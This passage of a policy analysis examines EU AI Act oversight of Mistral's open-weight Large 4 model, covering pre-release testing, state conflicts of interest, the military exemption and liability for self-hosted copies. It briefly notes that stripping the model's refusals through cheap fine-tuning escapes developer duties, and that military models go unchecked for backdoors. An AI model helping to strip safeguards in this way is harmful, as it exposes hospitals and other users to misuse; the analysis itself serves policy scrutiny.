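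Mistral has not named the "state authorities" to which it offered a less moderated version of Large 4 for testing. They could have been ANSSI and INESIA, or the armed forces' AI agency, or a foreign government. The AI Office, ANSSI and INESIA do not appear to have published any evaluation of Large 4.

The timing also limited what these tests could achieve. The AI Act treats a model as on the market once its developer first offers it in the EU, paid or free, and offering it through an API counts. By that definition, Large 4 was on the market from the first day of the preview, so the authorities were testing a model that anyone could already use.

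To be useful, testing would have to start earlier. If the AI Office had received the weights in August, it could have tested Large 4 with the safeguards off, on the same simulated networks that UK AISI used, and compared it with the Chinese models already available. A result no better than Kimi K3's would have supported Mistral's view that the release was safe, while a much better result would have been a reason to delay it.

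### Customer, shareholder and regulator

The French state has several interests in Mistral. Its armed forces buy Mistral's models, and its digital directorate has tried them in government software. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, owns shares in the company. ANSSI qualifies the cloud services that some of the models run on. INESIA, which might test the models, answers jointly to the prime minister's security secretariat and to the economy ministry's department for business, whose job includes helping French companies grow.

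The Act reduces this conflict by having the Commission, not national governments, supervise general-purpose models. But the Commission also wants a European champion. It is paying for computing power, has proposed a public-purchasing law that would favour European suppliers, and is preparing a fund that could buy shares in AI companies.

This can matter even if no official is corrupt. Suppose the AI Office had concluded in October that Large 4 needed three more months of testing. Moonshot was about to release a stronger open model, ministers were praising Mistral as Europe's answer to the American cut-off, and the office's superiors were promoting technological sovereignty. Officials could easily have persuaded themselves that the evidence for a delay was too weak. They would face less such pressure over an American or Chinese model.

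The Act's history gives some grounds for concern. In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the text, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper that opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral had campaigned against such rules. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, was one of its advisers and shareholders. The company's defenders argued that strict rules would hand the market to American companies. In February 2024, weeks after governments had agreed on the final text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, and several members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral had misled them.

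Mistral has continued to lobby in public. When it introduced a licence in May 2024 that barred commercial use of a new model, Mistral (2024) wrote that it had raised its voice "to defend openness in AI" and would continue to do so. In July 2025 Arthur Mensch joined dozens of other European executives in asking the Commission to pause the Act's main duties for two years. In his foreword to a Mistral policy paper for Europe, Mensch warns that dependence on foreign technology could lead to surveillance, economic decline and the erosion of democratic freedoms.

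This record shows that Mistral had access to decision-makers and that its arguments often matched the French government's, but not that it got its way. The binding rules survived in 2023, and when the EU later postponed part of the Act, it delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for models like Mistral's. Many larger companies had also asked for a delay. France might have opposed the rules even without lobbying, since it wanted a domestic AI industry.

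Supporters of public purchasing reply that a customer can get things from a company that a regulator can't. The armed forces ministry can demand access to training records, insist on its own tests and refuse to pay until Mistral fixes a fault. It can also withhold the next order under its framework agreement. A regulator must first prove a breach of the law and may then spend years in court. Mistral also has a strong incentive to keep a customer whose confidence helps it sell to others.

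A state has leverage over a developer whose models it buys and funds, but it uses that leverage to meet its own needs as a buyer. An army wants a model that works, protects secret information and doesn't refuse instructions. It has little reason to insist on stronger safeguards in the public weights to protect a Polish hospital from criminals. The state also loses leverage as it becomes more dependent on the developer, so Mensch's warning to the French army about Mythos applies to Mistral too.

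CAISI has a similar conflict of interest in the United States, but it publishes detailed results. The Commission could do the same for European models. The Act already requires it to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models. If the Commission also published its decision on Large 4, with reasons, outsiders could judge whether it treats Mistral as it treats OpenAI. Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, reports that Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, has criticised the EU for learning of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

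### Military and national security uses

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. EU governments insisted on this exemption because the treaties leave national security to them. It covers GenIAl.intradef, the French forces' office assistant, and would also cover a Helsing drone with a Mistral model on board.

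The exemption depends on how people use a system. Large 4 is on sale to everyone, so Mistral keeps its duties as the developer of a general-purpose model even if the army is its largest customer. If the army fine-tuned a copy to plan operations, the resulting system would be exempt. If the interior ministry then borrowed that system to help police analyse evidence, the system would come under the Act, which classifies some police uses as high-risk.

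Cyber defence is harder to classify because the same people often protect civilian and military networks. An intelligence agency that uses a model to look for foreign spies is doing national security work, but a hospital that uses the same model to scan its own code is not. An agency such as ANSSI does both kinds of work, and a system with both purposes has to follow the Act.

The exemption leaves a gap where mistakes could be most serious. No EU regulator will check whether a military model contains a backdoor or picks the wrong target. International humanitarian law still applies, and national courts and parliaments still have oversight, but to use it they need information that defence ministries tend to keep secret. A government could close part of the gap by having an independent body test such models in confidence and report to a parliamentary committee.

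### Who answers for a self-hosted model?

The Commission's strongest power over a general-purpose model is to require its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Such an order takes effect within hours for a closed model, but Mistral cannot recall copies of Large 4 that users have already downloaded. A fine might change how Mistral releases its next model, but it would not affect those copies either. The AI Office's work on an open-weight model is therefore most useful before release.

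Mistral plans to tighten Large 4's safeguards over the coming months, but KIberblick points out that organisations running the weights themselves will get the improvements only if they install a new version. An attacker won't install it, and a careful hospital may need weeks to test it first.

Someone who modifies the model usually takes on no new duties as a developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, they count as its new provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold for systemic-risk models is a third of 10²⁵ operations. An eight-chip server running at 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip would need about 13 years to reach that threshold. Removing the model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computation, so somebody could publish an unrestricted Large 4 without having to evaluate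 it or report incidents. Mistral remains responsible under the Act only for the model it released.

The organisation that uses the model has the clearest responsibility. A grid company that builds Large 4 into a safety component would count as the provider of a high-risk system, because it chose that purpose. From December 2027 it would have to manage the risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough. National authorities will check most of this, but preparation has been slow. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their contact point, and only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to Yicai.

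People harmed by a model may soon have a stronger claim against its developer. A new EU directive on defective products treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A patient injured because of a defective model could claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless, and a disclaimer in the licence would not defeat the claim. The current version of Large 4 came out too early to be covered, but later versions should be. The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but this exclusion is unlikely to cover a model that Mistral also sells.

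The new directive compensates only individuals, so a hospital that hosts its own model couldn't use it to recover its own losses. A manufacturer can also avoid liability if it supplied a safety update and the user didn't install it. A hospital that keeps an old version running for continuity could therefore have to pay for a fault that Mistral has already fixed. It should record why it postponed an update, and agree beforehand with its insurer and any support company on who pays if the old version fails.
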